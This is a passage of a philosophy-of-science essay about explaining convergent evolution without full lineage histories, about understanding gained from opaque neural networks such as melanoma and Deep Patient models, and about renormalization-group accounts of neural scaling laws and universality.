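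Sticker also holds that an explanation works because it leaves things out, and that a complete record of every transaction in a country would not contain macroeconomics. This seems overstated. An economist could add up the transactions to get the country's total spending, much as a physicist could calculate the temperature from the speed and mass of every molecule. But the record doesn't show which of the countless totals one could calculate are worth using in an explanation. Total cholesterol, for example, is just as easy to calculate from its parts, but it is the wrong total for predicting heart disease.

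## Does explaining convergent evolution require each lineage's history?

Biologists seldom know the full history of a convergent trait. *Towards the Recapitulation of Ancient History in the Laboratory* (2012) lists some reasons: the fossil record is incomplete, later mutations have overwritten ancestral DNA, and evolution in nature takes too long to watch. If explaining a trait required that history, most explanations of convergence could never be completed. Michael Strevens thinks these explanations probably are incomplete, while Emily Sullivan thinks they need not be.

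### Complete explanations or sketches?

Explanations in economics put psychological processes in a black box, relying on them without describing how they work. Explanations in psychology do the same with neurons. In *The Whole Story* (2017), Strevens asks whether such explanations are complete or only sketches of longer ones. He tests this on convergent evolution because it seems to offer a strong reason to call them complete. If very different mechanisms produce the same trait, the mechanisms look irrelevant to explaining it. The argument might even extend to thought and language.

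Hearing illustrates the argument. Birds and mammals locate sounds by similar computations in quite different neural circuits, an example that Dewhurst (2018) attributes to another contributor in a review of *Explanation and Integration in Mind and Brain Science*, the book containing Strevens's chapter. One useful cue is that a sound from the side reaches the nearer ear first. If the ears are 5 centimetres apart, the delay is at most about 0.15 milliseconds, the time sound takes to travel that far. Detecting this delay greatly helps an animal that hunts in the dark, which explains why birds and mammals might both evolve the ability, without reference to their neurons or ancestors.

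Strevens nevertheless tentatively concludes that such explanations are incomplete. His main reason, as Sullivan reports in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, is that we don't know whether features unique to each species' evolutionary history made a difference to what evolved, and Strevens suspects that they did. Suppose owls could evolve precise hearing only because their ancestors had unusually fast nerve cells that served some other purpose. The advantage of hunting by ear would then not have been enough to produce precise hearing, and an explanation that cited only that advantage would omit a difference-maker. On Strevens's general account, we may leave out a detail only if we can still derive the outcome without it.

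In another review of the book, Hardcastle (2018) reads the chapter as more favorable to black boxes. She reports that Strevens thinks the best explanation of how animals solve a problem describes what their solutions share, and that it is a separate question why a fly's eye has its particular structure. The distinction is sound, but if flies needed a peculiar history to evolve eyes at all, the advantage of seeing still doesn't fully explain why flies are among the animals that have them.

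### Sullivan's reply

Sullivan thinks Strevens has misidentified the problem. In her view, the problem is that biologists lack evidence connecting the general model to a particular species, not that they can't see how that species evolved. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. With enough evidence of the connection, she argues, the explanation could succeed even if the way the species evolved remained a black box.

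Some of that evidence can come from outside biology. *Physical explanations in evolutionary biology* (Hermida and Ladyman, 2025) discusses deep-sea invertebrates, which have adapted to high pressure by changing their physical properties. Water pressure rises by about one atmosphere for every ten metres of depth, so any lineage that moves down to 4,000 metres has to cope with about 400 atmospheres. We can establish this without knowing an animal's genes. It shows that selection was at work, but not that every lineage under the same selection would have evolved the same trait.

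Sullivan's reply works if the missing evidence turns out to favour the model. If biologists learned that the owls' peculiar history made no difference, they could leave it out without ever finding out what it was. Learning that it did make a difference would also remove the uncertainty, but it would reveal a gap in the explanation. Sullivan would probably accept this, since she allows that hidden details matter when they affect the result being explained. Her disagreement with Strevens is then largely about what biologists would find if they could check.

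### Replaying the tape

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that history mattered enormously in evolution. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and letting it run again. He predicted that evolution would follow "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken", as quoted in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* (2016). He called evolution's dependence on earlier events contingency.

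Gould based his case on the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit containing fossils of strange animals from about 508 million years ago. Simon Conway Morris did some of the research on those fossils that Gould admired, but he drew the opposite conclusion. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010), he points out that unrelated lineages often arrive at the same solution. For example, many microbes swim with a rotating tail, and its motor evolved separately in bacteria and in archaea, the other major group of simple cells. Both groups have also repeatedly adapted to very hot or very salty water. Conway Morris thinks these convergences might help us predict microbes on other planets.

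The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Powell, Mikhalevich and Clayton write in *Convergent minds* that Gould's thesis mainly concerned animal body plans. He thought the plans that exist are a small fraction of those that would have worked equally well. The repeated evolution of wings in vertebrates is weak evidence against that, because all vertebrates inherited the same body plan.

Lists of convergences also leave out the cases in which nothing converged. *Why Hasn't Evolution Made Another Platypus?*, an article in Nautilus, describes some of these. Cuba has a hummingbird the size of a bumblebee and the solenodon, an archaic mammal with venomous saliva. New Zealand's only native mammals, apart from seals, are three species of bat. To find out how predictable evolution is, a biologist would have to count the islands where nothing like the solenodon evolved as well as the lineages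 that evolved wings.

*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) points out that "contingency" can mean either that an event was unlikely or that it depended on an earlier event. Strevens's worry requires contingency in the second sense, because if two identical populations in identical conditions evolved differently by pure chance, a fuller account of what happened before they separated wouldn't explain the difference.

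This kind of dependence often arises when a mutation's effect varies with which others are present. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (2021) explains that if every mutation had the same effect whatever came before it, later changes would not depend on earlier ones. The haemoglobin of highland birds shows such dependence.

### Citrate in Lenski's flasks

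Nobody can rerun the evolution of owls, but microbiologists can do something close to it with bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in flasks of sugary broth. Every day his team moves 1% of each population to fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold over six to seven generations. They regularly freeze samples, which they can revive later.

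Much of the evolution was repeatable. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017) reports that over 50,000 generations a typical population became about 70% fitter than its ancestor, while typical pairs of populations differed in fitness by only a few percent. Selection for growth in the flasks can explain the increase without specifying the mutations in each flask.

The broth also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. At about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to grow on it. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that after 30 years it was still the only one of the twelve populations to do so, although all of them had citrate available.

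One success in twelve could have been luck, if the necessary mutation was extremely rare but equally likely in any flask at any time. Alternatively, the mutation might have been possible or useful only after other mutations had occurred. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (2026) describes an experiment that can separate these possibilities. Researchers start many new populations from a sample frozen at generation N and others from a sample frozen K generations later, then let them all evolve again. If success was only luck, the two samples should succeed equally often. If the later sample succeeds more often, something that happened during those K generations made success more likely.

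Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski published such replays in 2008. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, nor among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones sampled in the first 15,000 generations. Later clones evolved the ability to use citrate significantly more often. Blount and his colleagues concluded that by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before the ability appeared, some mutation had made it easier to evolve.

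This is good evidence about the importance of history, and the biologists had it in 2008, before they knew which mutations were responsible. Sullivan is therefore right that one can test whether hidden details matter without first finding out what they are. In this case the test went against the simple model, in which bacteria surrounded by unused food evolve to eat it. To find out why, the biologists had to identify the mutations. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally off when there is oxygen. In the successful population, a duplication had placed a copy of the gene next to a genetic switch that works in oxygen.

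*Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) challenges the idea that the evolution of citrate use in Lenski's *E. coli* was a rare event. When researchers gave *E. coli* citrate as its only carbon source, they isolated many independent citrate users within 12 to 100 generations. These had the same kind of mutation as the one in Lenski's flask. So *E. coli* can evolve to use citrate without the long history of Lenski's population.

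The result does not explain why eleven populations failed to evolve the ability in Lenski's broth, where glucose is also available. Leon and colleagues conclude that the innovation depended on a population keeping its potential for citrate use until competition had subsided. Whether a lineage's history matters can apparently depend on the kind of selection it is under. An explanation that leaves out that history must therefore specify quite precisely the conditions in which the lineage evolved.

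Gould took contingency as a sign that natural selection alone can't explain the large-scale pattern of life. McConwell and Currie, in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, reply that anyone who argues this way has to identify where the contingency comes from. Selection can be a source of it. If selection spread an early mutation because it helped bacteria grow on glucose, and that mutation later made citrate use possible, then selection produced a contingent outcome.

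### Lizards on islands

To study repeated evolution in animals, biologists mostly rely on cases that have already occurred in nature. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency* mentions a famous one, the *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean. On Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, these lizards have evolved up to six body types, each suited to a different perch. Lizards that live low on tree trunks have long legs and run fast, while those on twigs have short legs and creep. Family trees built from DNA show that similar lizards on different islands are mostly not close relatives, so the types must have evolved repeatedly.

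Biologists could establish this without knowing which genes lengthen a lizard's legs, because they used DNA only as a record of ancestry. The repetition is strong evidence that perches explain leg length on all four islands, whatever else happened there. But Puerto Rico has only five of the types and Jamaica only four, and selection for suitable legs doesn't by itself explain why some are missing.

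A field experiment in the Bahamas shows more exactly what history can affect. After a hurricane removed the lizards from several tiny islands, Jason Kolbe and colleagues put one male and one female on each of seven. They picked the pairs at random from a larger island with thicker vegetation. As they had predicted, legs became shorter on all seven islands, where the lizards had to perch on narrower branches. But populations whose founders had longer legs still had longer legs than the others at the end of the experiment.

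Whether an explanation needs a lineage's history depends on what is being explained. The narrow branches explain why legs became shorter everywhere, regardless of who the founders were. But explaining why legs are longer on one small island than on the next requires mentioning the founders. Strevens and Sullivan could agree on both points. A black-box explanation is safer when the trait is described coarsely, because more histories lead to "shorter legs" than to any exact length.

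### When the history repeats itself

A trait can depend on history and still evolve in every lineage. Suppose mutation A helps bacteria from the start, and mutation B helps only bacteria that already have A. Nearly every large population will acquire A and then B. B depends on an earlier event, but that event isn't peculiar to any one population, because selection reliably produces it. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* reports this combination in starving bacteria, which showed both extreme parallelism and frequent contingency.

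This narrows Strevens's objection. Earlier mutations make a general explanation incomplete only if they mattered and some lineages acquired them while others, under the same selection, did not.

Experiments don't support a general rule about how often that happens. In *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (2013), a virus's history affected its genes but not its observable traits, so a black-box account of those traits would still hold. But in *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (2023), both depended on the bacteria's genetic background. Patton, Meraz and colleagues found in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* (2025) that history can also restrict how far *E. coli* diversifies. The evidence Sullivan asks for will therefore have to be gathered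 separately for each trait.

### Parallel change through shared genes

Biologists often distinguish convergence in a narrow sense from parallelism. In narrow convergence, lineages reach similar traits from different starting points and by different developmental routes. For instance, a bird's wing surface is made of feathers, while a bat's is skin stretched between long fingers. In parallelism, lineages evolve the trait separately by changing or reusing developmental genes inherited from a common ancestor.

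Such genes can be very old. In the 1980s biologists discovered, to their great surprise, that animals as different as insects and mammals share a stretch of about 180 DNA letters called the homeobox. *What is Evo-Devo?* explains that the homeobox encodes the part of a protein that attaches to DNA, which allows the protein to help control other genes during development.

*Pax6*, a gene that contains a homeobox, helps build eyes in both flies and mice. A fly's eye has hundreds of small lenses and a mouse's has one, so they look like a good case of convergence. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory switched on the mouse gene in parts of developing flies that don't normally grow eyes. The flies grew extra eyes on their legs and wings, and these were fly eyes, not mouse eyes.

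Eyes recur, then, partly because sight is useful and partly because both lineages inherited a gene that could organize the building of an eye. The gene is a lower-level fact, but we can't drop it as a detail of one lineage, because both lineages share it. The same goes for *Eda*, the gene behind armour loss in sticklebacks. By Ross's standard, which favours whatever factor accounts for the most cases, a gene may belong in the explanation alongside selection.

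Gould welcomed examples like *Pax6*. In his last major book (2002), he argued that much apparent convergence is really parallelism, and so reflects what lineages inherited as well as selection. Conway Morris's supporters can answer that a shared gene doesn't guarantee a shared result, and that selection still had to produce two working eyes with very different optics. Both points seem right. How much inheritance and selection each contributed depends on whether an animal without *Pax6* would have evolved eyes by some other means, and we can't learn that by comparing two lineages that both have the gene.

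That limits how far natural replays can establish Sullivan's link. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, argue that repeated evolution can count as a natural experiment under the right conditions, but that people have lumped together cases with very different causes. Suppose twenty lineages evolve the same trait using a gene from one common ancestor. They provide twenty tests of whether lineages with that gene evolve the trait, but don't test whether lineages without it would. To know what the twenty cases test, a biologist needs some low-level detail, namely whether the lineages share the gene, but not the full history of each one.

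## Can an opaque model help us understand the world?

Sullivan's reply to Strevens comes at the end of *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, a paper mainly about deep neural networks. She cites universality and convergent evolution as phenomena that scientists explain without knowing all the details, and argues that people can also learn from networks whose workings nobody can follow. She asks whether such a network can help us understand something else, such as a disease. She agrees that opacity makes it harder to answer the separate question of how the network itself works.

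### Factorials and checkerboards

Sullivan starts with a program that computes factorials. The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24. A recursive program first computes the factorial of 3, which requires the factorial of 2, and so on down to 1, and then multiplies on the way back up. An iterative program starts at 1 and keeps a running product: 1, 2, 6, 24. A programmer who wants to check the calculation partway through needs the iterative version. A climate scientist whose model uses a factorial can ignore the difference, because both programs give the same answer. Sullivan calls it an implementation black box when the scientist knows what a step does but not how the computer carries it out.

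Her second example is Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation, which he originally ran with coins on a checkerboard. Two kinds of coin stand for two groups of people, and empty squares stand for vacant houses. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. A coin with eight neighbours will stay even if five of them are of the other kind. Yet the board is segregated by the time the coins stop moving.

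Schelling's model runs equally well on a Go board or in any programming language, and we learn the same thing about segregation each time. Sullivan uses it to distinguish three levels of black box:

- At the lowest level, we don't know how the computer performs a routine step such as multiplication.
- At a middle level, we know the rule but can't follow its effects. Nobody can say in advance which coins will move or in what order, and the order changes from run to run, but the board ends up segregated anyway.
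- At the highest level, we know only the inputs and outputs. If all we knew was that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out, we could hardly use the model to explain anything.

Sullivan thinks that only the highest level rules out understanding, and that below it the main obstacle is link uncertainty, the lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to explain. Schelling showed how a city could become segregated even without institutional racism, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. Explaining why real cities are segregated also required evidence that people move for the reason the model assumes. W. A. V. Clark tested this in the early 1990s and found limited evidence that they do. His findings made the model more useful for understanding cities, even though they added nothing to what was known about the coins.

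### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan puts neural networks below the highest level of opacity. The people who build a network choose its layers, data and training procedure, and they test it on examples it hasn't seen. They can also draw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer. But they can't interpret the weights that training produces. Joel Dudley, who helped build one of the networks she discusses, said that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

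She compares three networks from 2016 to 2018 that she considers about equally opaque, to show that something other than opacity limits understanding. Networks have improved enormously since then, but her argument depends on the evidence around each network, not on how well it performs.

Sullivan thinks the model that gives the most understanding is one that classifies photographs of skin as melanoma or harmless moles. Its developers reported that it did better than dermatologists. Doctors already knew a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, and used appearance to decide which moles to biopsy. This knowledge connects the network to the disease, so she thinks doctors can use the network to help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The developers trained it mostly on white skin, which limits the patients to whom this applies.

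Sullivan's second example is Deep Patient, the network that Dudley worked on, which predicted disease from medical records. Its developers trained it on the records of about 700,000 people and tested its predictions for 78 conditions on 76,214 patients. It was good at predicting schizophrenia, which doctors find difficult to predict, but surprisingly bad at predicting diabetes without complications. The developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests in a record is a poor guide to the patient's risk. Sullivan infers that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the development of disease. She thinks the network shows that many diseases can be predicted from records, and that it suggests correlations worth investigating, but that it doesn't explain why a particular patient fell ill.

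The last network, developed by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, classified faces by sexual orientation using photographs of white Americans from dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell which of two men was gay 91% of the time, and which of two women 83% of the time. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they noted that many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming. Those features are not evidence that hormones shape the face. Sullivan adds that much of the existing evidence counts against the theory, so she ranks this network last despite its accuracy.

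The comparison gives good reason to think that outside evidence matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. If three plants in equally poor soil grow to different heights because they get different amounts of water, then water matters, but all three might have grown taller in better soil.

The last example also depends on knowing something about what the network does. Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* describes how saliency maps showed that the network placed a lot of weight on make-up and hairstyle. Without this information, the link to hormones would have looked stronger than it was. In this later paper, Sullivan accepts that opacity creates an internal problem as well as an external one. Before we compare the features a network seems to use with the world, we have to check that it really uses them. She thinks we should check more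 thoroughly when a mistake would do more harm, as it could with a theory that people's sexuality can be read from their faces.

### Is a network like a factorial?

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart objected in 2022 that the factorial example is misleading. We don't need to look inside a factorial program because we know exactly which function it computes. We have no comparable knowledge of a network, even one that only reads handwritten digits. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the standard collection of handwritten digits that size contains 70,000 labelled examples. Nobody can write down a short rule that gives the right answer for all the other images, or one that gives the network's answer. Schelling's model doesn't help either, because Schelling chose the rule that moves the coins, while a network's rule comes from training.

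Räz and Beisbart also think that saliency maps reveal too little to fill the gap. A map applies to one image, and the map for a similar image may be quite different. Some maps aren't reliable even for that image. Räz and Beisbart cite a 2018 study that checked whether maps changed when researchers scrambled a network's weights or the labels in its training data. Some widely used methods failed these checks, so they can produce convincing pictures that have little to do with what the network learned.

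Räz and Beisbart's main objection is that Sullivan's claim is true only of a weak kind of understanding. They accept that an opaque network can make accurate predictions, reveal connections within a subject and give researchers ideas to pursue, but they don't think this amounts to knowing why something happens. They also doubt that Deep Patient gives a how-possibly explanation of disease. It shows how schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records, but not how the disease could arise. Schelling's model, by contrast, describes a process that could segregate a city.

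This last point seems right, and it weakens the comparison with Schelling considerably. Sullivan could answer Räz and Beisbart's general objection by saying that whatever is missing is more link uncertainty. They reply that the two problems are hard to separate. To find out whether a network relies on a feature unrelated to the disease, we have to find out which features it relies on, and that is knowledge of the network. The sexual-orientation network supports them, but we don't need to know everything about a network to learn this. Someone who has established that a network relies on hairstyle can still ignore most of its weights.

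### Ink and subway lines

In *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, Shech and Tamir (2023) distinguish two kinds of detail in a model. Some details are mere implementation, like the choice of red or blue ink for a map. Others are more like the connections between stations on a subway map, which mislead the passenger if they're wrong. They argue that details of the second kind can also be irrelevant to what we want to understand, but that we shouldn't confuse the two kinds.

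Sullivan replies in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (ML means machine learning) that whether a detail is relevant depends on what we are trying to understand. The programming language makes no difference to an explanation of segregation, but it could matter to an engineer who wants to know why a program crashes. This is correct, and it fits the cholesterol case, in which the two components mattered to one disease but not to another. But we still need to distinguish relevant details from irrelevant ones once we have decided what to study. If we are studying melanoma, the features that the network uses to identify it are relevant and the programming language is not.

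Shech and Tamir also separate two ways the link can fail. The model may lack empirical support, or it may fail to represent the thing we are interested in. Sullivan largely accepts this and gives an example of the second failure. Medical researchers trained a network to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, hoping it would help doctors plan treatment. The network was very accurate, but it rated asthma patients as low-risk. They were low-risk because hospitals already gave them special care. A doctor who treated them less urgently because of the rating would have removed the cause of their low death rate.

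Shech and Tamir suggest that in such cases a network helps us understand how features in the data are related, but that we shouldn't expect it to explain why. Sullivan thinks this sets the goal too low, since researchers usually want to understand patients, not data. A network can point researchers to a possible cause, which they then have to confirm by other means. Much of the disagreement disappears if we ask how much of the explanation comes from the network. In the pneumonia case, the network found a real relation between asthma and survival, but explaining it required knowing how hospitals treated patients with asthma.

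Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan has misdescribed what is missing. Such networks are well connected to the world, because researchers train them on real observations. But we usually don't know the causal mechanism behind the relation a network has found, which Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty. This fits the pneumonia case well, since the network's developers had plenty of evidence that asthma went with survival, but the network didn't show why. Jensen therefore compares networks to phenomenological models, which describe observed regularities without saying what produces them. For example, a table of high tides compiled from past tides might be accurate for years without including any information about the Moon's gravity, which is the main cause of the tides.

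### Does the network contain an explanation?

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), Beisbart tries to reconcile the two sides. He imagines a scientist who knows how to train a network and uses it once, say to predict a thunderstorm. To understand why the storm occurs, the scientist must have an explanation that is at least roughly correct, accept it for good reason, and be able to reason with it, for instance to say what would have happened if the air had been drier.

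Beisbart then writes out the network's prediction as an argument: the temperature and pressure today have certain values, tomorrow's weather depends on them in the way the network's function describes, and therefore there will be a storm. The middle step might contain a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism, but the scientist can't tell. Conventional weather simulations are also too complicated for anyone to follow, but their programmers built them on the Navier-Stokes equations, so we know they contain relevant physics.

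In 2021, for example, Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained 32 networks to forecast the weather worldwide, using almost no meteorological theory. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, and later networks have outperformed conventional models. Beisbart points out that such success reduces link uncertainty but doesn't solve the problem. We could have excellent evidence that a network tracks the weather and still not know whether anything in it would explain a storm.

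Researchers have occasionally found an explanation inside a network. Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained one on the orbits of planets and moons, then searched for a formula that matched the forces it computed, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in Newton's second and third laws of motion, which makes the result an example of what Beisbart calls "explanation in, explanation out".

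His position is conciliatory because he thinks scientists can learn about causes by running a model many times with different inputs. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger did this with a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees. They trained it on the Earth's temperature and the factors that change how much energy the atmosphere gains or loses. It reproduced the observed warming only when they included human influences. This supports the conclusion that human activity causes at least some of the warming, and scientists can draw that conclusion without understanding how the model works inside.

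Two conditions have to hold, though. The model must accurately track the relation between the inputs and the outcome, even for inputs the researchers have changed, and the change must not be a proxy for another cause missing from the data. The pneumonia network fails the second condition because a record of asthma is also a proxy for the special care. In climate science, researchers know enough physics to judge whether the conditions hold. Beisbart seems right that a network can add to an explanation in this way but rarely supplies one from scratch.

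Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, attributes understanding to the networks themselves. In Freeborn's view, a system understands something if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable connections to its target and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn thinks many networks meet this standard but fall short of the scientific ideal of understanding, partly because they do little to unify different phenomena. Even if that is right, a network that forecasts storms could meet the standard without its users knowing why a particular storm occurred.

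### Are networks toy models?

Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* argues that deep networks work in much the same way as minimal models, despite having millions of weights. In Schelling's model of segregation, coins represent residents, moving costs nothing, and only a coin's neighbours affect whether it moves, so the model resembles no real city. Deep networks also distort what they represent. The melanoma network needed images 299 pixels square, so its developers had to resize their photographs, and a trained network may rely on proxies and ignore real causes.

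Philosophers who think a model must resemble its target would conclude that such a network doesn't represent anything. Sullivan prefers James Nguyen's view that a model represents its target if we have a key for translating facts about the model into claims about the target. Nguyen's example is a photograph of Barack Obama with the colours inverted. It looks less like him than an ordinary photograph does, but anyone who knows about the inversion can learn just as much from it.

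Sullivan thinks the translation for a network would take two steps. We would first use a method such as a saliency map to get from the weights to features that people recognize, such as differences in pigment, and then connect those features to the disease. She concedes that we may not know the right key for a given network, and that this may be where opacity becomes a problem. She adds that readers who reject Nguyen's view can drop the question of representation and ask instead whether a network's idealizations have failed, though she leaves open what exactly counts as failure.

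The comparison with toy models overlooks an important difference, which is that people may not know all of a network's falsehoods. Schelling knew which falsehoods his model contained because he chose them, so other people could ask whether each one mattered. Some of a network's falsehoods are also chosen, such as the resized photographs. But if training leads a network to treat hairstyle as a sign of something else, nobody chose that idealization, and it may be that nobody knows about it. It therefore counts as unknown detail rather than misstated detail.

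Kieval argued in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026) that generic networks, which people apply off the shelf to almost any data, fall short of scientific representation. On most accounts, scientists use a model as a representation by treating its parts as standing for parts of the world, as Schelling did with coins and empty squares. People who train and use a generic network instead read off its predictions. Examining the inside of a network might reveal that it uses some recognizable feature, but Kieval thinks doing so mainly explains the network and needn't give scientists something they can use to reason about the world.

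Kieval worries that the word "representation" would mean very little if the standard were relaxed to include anything that supports inferences about something else. He prefers to ask how a network's designers used their knowledge of the subject. His main example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers built in a preference for distances between amino acids that obey the triangle inequality. If one amino acid is 5 units from a second, and the second is 4 units from a third, then the first and third can't be more than 9 units apart. Kieval thinks constraints like this give scientists some reason to believe that a network has picked up real structure, even when they can't see what it has learned.

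Kieval's distinction matters because the generic approach is common. *Machine learning and theory ladenness* (2026) argues that people who build machine-learning models for science mostly ignore the theory of the subject. But Kieval acknowledges that the reason he offers is only partial. The triangle inequality rules out impossible shapes, and it would do so even if the rest of what a network had learned were an accident of its training data.

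### A ruler in the photograph

When physicists leave details out of a renormalization group (RG) explanation, a calculation shows why most of those details don't matter, including ones nobody has measured. Physicists still rely partly on water's measured exponent to put water in the right universality class, so Sullivan is right that evidence from outside the model matters in physics too.

Nobody has a calculation like that for the details hidden in a typical trained network, and some of those details may matter a great deal. Suppose doctors tend to put a ruler next to a mole when they are worried about it. In a collection of 1,000 photographs, 450 of the 500 melanomas have rulers next to them, and so do 50 of the 500 harmless moles. A network that ignored the skin and reported melanoma whenever it detected a ruler would be right 900 times. A network that had learned to recognize melanoma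 might be right just as often. Both should again score about 90% on more photographs from the same doctors. But at a clinic that puts a ruler in every photograph, the first network would classify every mole as a melanoma.

All the medical knowledge that Sullivan cites would still be true, but knowing that melanomas look different from harmless moles wouldn't tell doctors whether the network was responding to that difference. The link therefore has two parts, one between the network's answer and some feature of the photograph, and one between that feature and the disease. Sullivan's ranking mostly measures the second part. The first part requires evidence about the network, though not about every weight.

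Researchers can get much of this evidence without looking inside the network. They can edit only the ruler out of a photograph and see whether the answer changes, which is an intervention in the sense used for the peg and the pigeon. They can also test the network at clinics where doctors use rulers differently. Before they knew which mutations were responsible, Blount and his colleagues showed that a population's history affected its later evolution. Poor results at a new clinic would likewise show that some hidden detail mattered, even if nobody yet suspected the ruler.

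Training more networks on the same photographs would be less informative. If ten networks with different random starting weights gave the same answers, we could conclude that the particular weights made little difference, much as the board makes little difference if the same segregated pattern appears on a checkerboard and a Go board. But all ten networks might have learned about rulers, because they had seen the same rulers in the photographs, so their agreement wouldn't show that their answers depended on the disease.

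Räz and Beisbart suggest that mathematicians could help by proving limits on how badly a network can do on new cases. A strong enough proof would come closest to what the RG provides, since it would cover details nobody thought to test. However, any such proof has to assume something about the new cases. If it assumes they come from the same source as the old ones, it will cover more photographs from the same doctors but not photographs from the clinic that uses a ruler every time.

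Establishing the second part of the link requires ordinary science. For Deep Patient, Sullivan suggests further statistical models, clinical trials and studies that follow patients over many years. If a network turned out to rely on a pattern of pigment that no dermatologist had noticed, doctors would have to find out whether the pattern is also associated with melanoma in other groups of patients, and biologists might look for the process that produces it. They could do this without knowing how the network's weights combine to detect the pattern.

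## Do differently built neural networks fall into universality classes?

When we want to explain a neural network itself, its opacity is harder to get around. Networks differ in their design, training data and random starting weights, so an account of one network's weights may not apply to any other. If networks formed universality classes, as magnets and fluids do, we could explain a whole class at once and ignore most of the differences between its members.

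People who call neural networks universal may mean that the networks improve in the same way as they get more data or grow larger, that they represent pictures and words in the same way internally, or that they solve a problem with the same algorithm. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, since two networks could improve at the same rate while using different algorithms. For each claim, it also matters whether anyone has derived that the networks' other differences don't affect the similarity, or has only measured or assumed it.

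### How errors shrink with more data

Researchers measure a network's errors by its loss, a number that training reduces. Above some floor, the loss typically falls as a power law when the network gets more data, computation or weights. These relationships are called neural scaling laws. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) uses the RG to derive such a law for the amount of data.

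They start from a network with infinitely many units in each layer. Its outputs follow a bell curve, and a function called the kernel, which gives the correlation between the outputs for any two inputs, describes them completely. Any function the network might learn is a sum of patterns called modes, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. If the kernel gives the kth mode a strength λₖ, then from P training examples the network learns

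fraction of mode k = λₖ / (λₖ + κ/P)

where κ measures how strongly training discourages the network from fitting its examples too closely.

Suppose κ is 1 and λₖ is 1/k². With 100 examples, the network learns 99% of the first mode, half of the tenth and 1% of the hundredth. With 10,000 examples, it learns half of the hundredth. Multiplying the data by 100 moves the boundary between learned and unlearned modes from the tenth mode to the hundredth. If the squared size of each mode in the target function also falls as 1/k², the error left in the unlearned modes shrinks tenfold, which is a power law with exponent 1/2. More generally, if λₖ falls as k^(−1−α) and the squared sizes as k^(−1−β), this part of the loss falls as P^(−β/(1+α)). Random variation between trained networks adds a part that falls as P^(−α/(1+α)).

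A mode's rank has the same role as distance in a magnet. Peraza Coppola and colleagues remove the hardest-to-learn modes a few at a time and rescale the ranks after each step. They stop at the boundary of what the network can learn, so the amount of data determines the number of steps.

Real networks have finitely many units, which adds a term containing the fourth power of the network's error. Changing the loss formula can add the same term. Most differences between magnets stop mattering because they shrink at each RG step, but this term grows, so it is RG-relevant. It still fades as data increases, because more data means fewer steps over which it can grow. Two networks that differ only in this term therefore become more alike with more data, and both approach the scaling law of the infinitely wide network.

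They approach it very slowly. In the main numerical example, α is 0.2 and β is 0.3, so the loss eventually falls as P^(−1/6) and the slowest-shrinking correction falls as P^(−1/3). Making that correction ten times smaller relative to the loss would take a million times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues accept that the corrections may be significant at any realistic amount of data.

This does derive irrelevance, but only for a narrow range of networks. It assumes a power law in the data, strong regularization (a large κ) and only a small departure from the infinitely wide case. So far it has been tested only in simulations. It also does not determine α and β. A magnet's exponents depend on a short list of features such as dimension and symmetry, whereas α and β can vary continuously with the data and the design of the network. Two designs with different kernels may not belong to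 the same class.

### What counts as scale?

Physicists can use the spacing between a magnet's atoms to decide what to average first, but neural networks offer several possible starting points. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, recommend renormalization as a guide to understanding networks, but they don't claim that modern networks are renormalizable in the strict sense used in physics or expect to find a single canonical scale.

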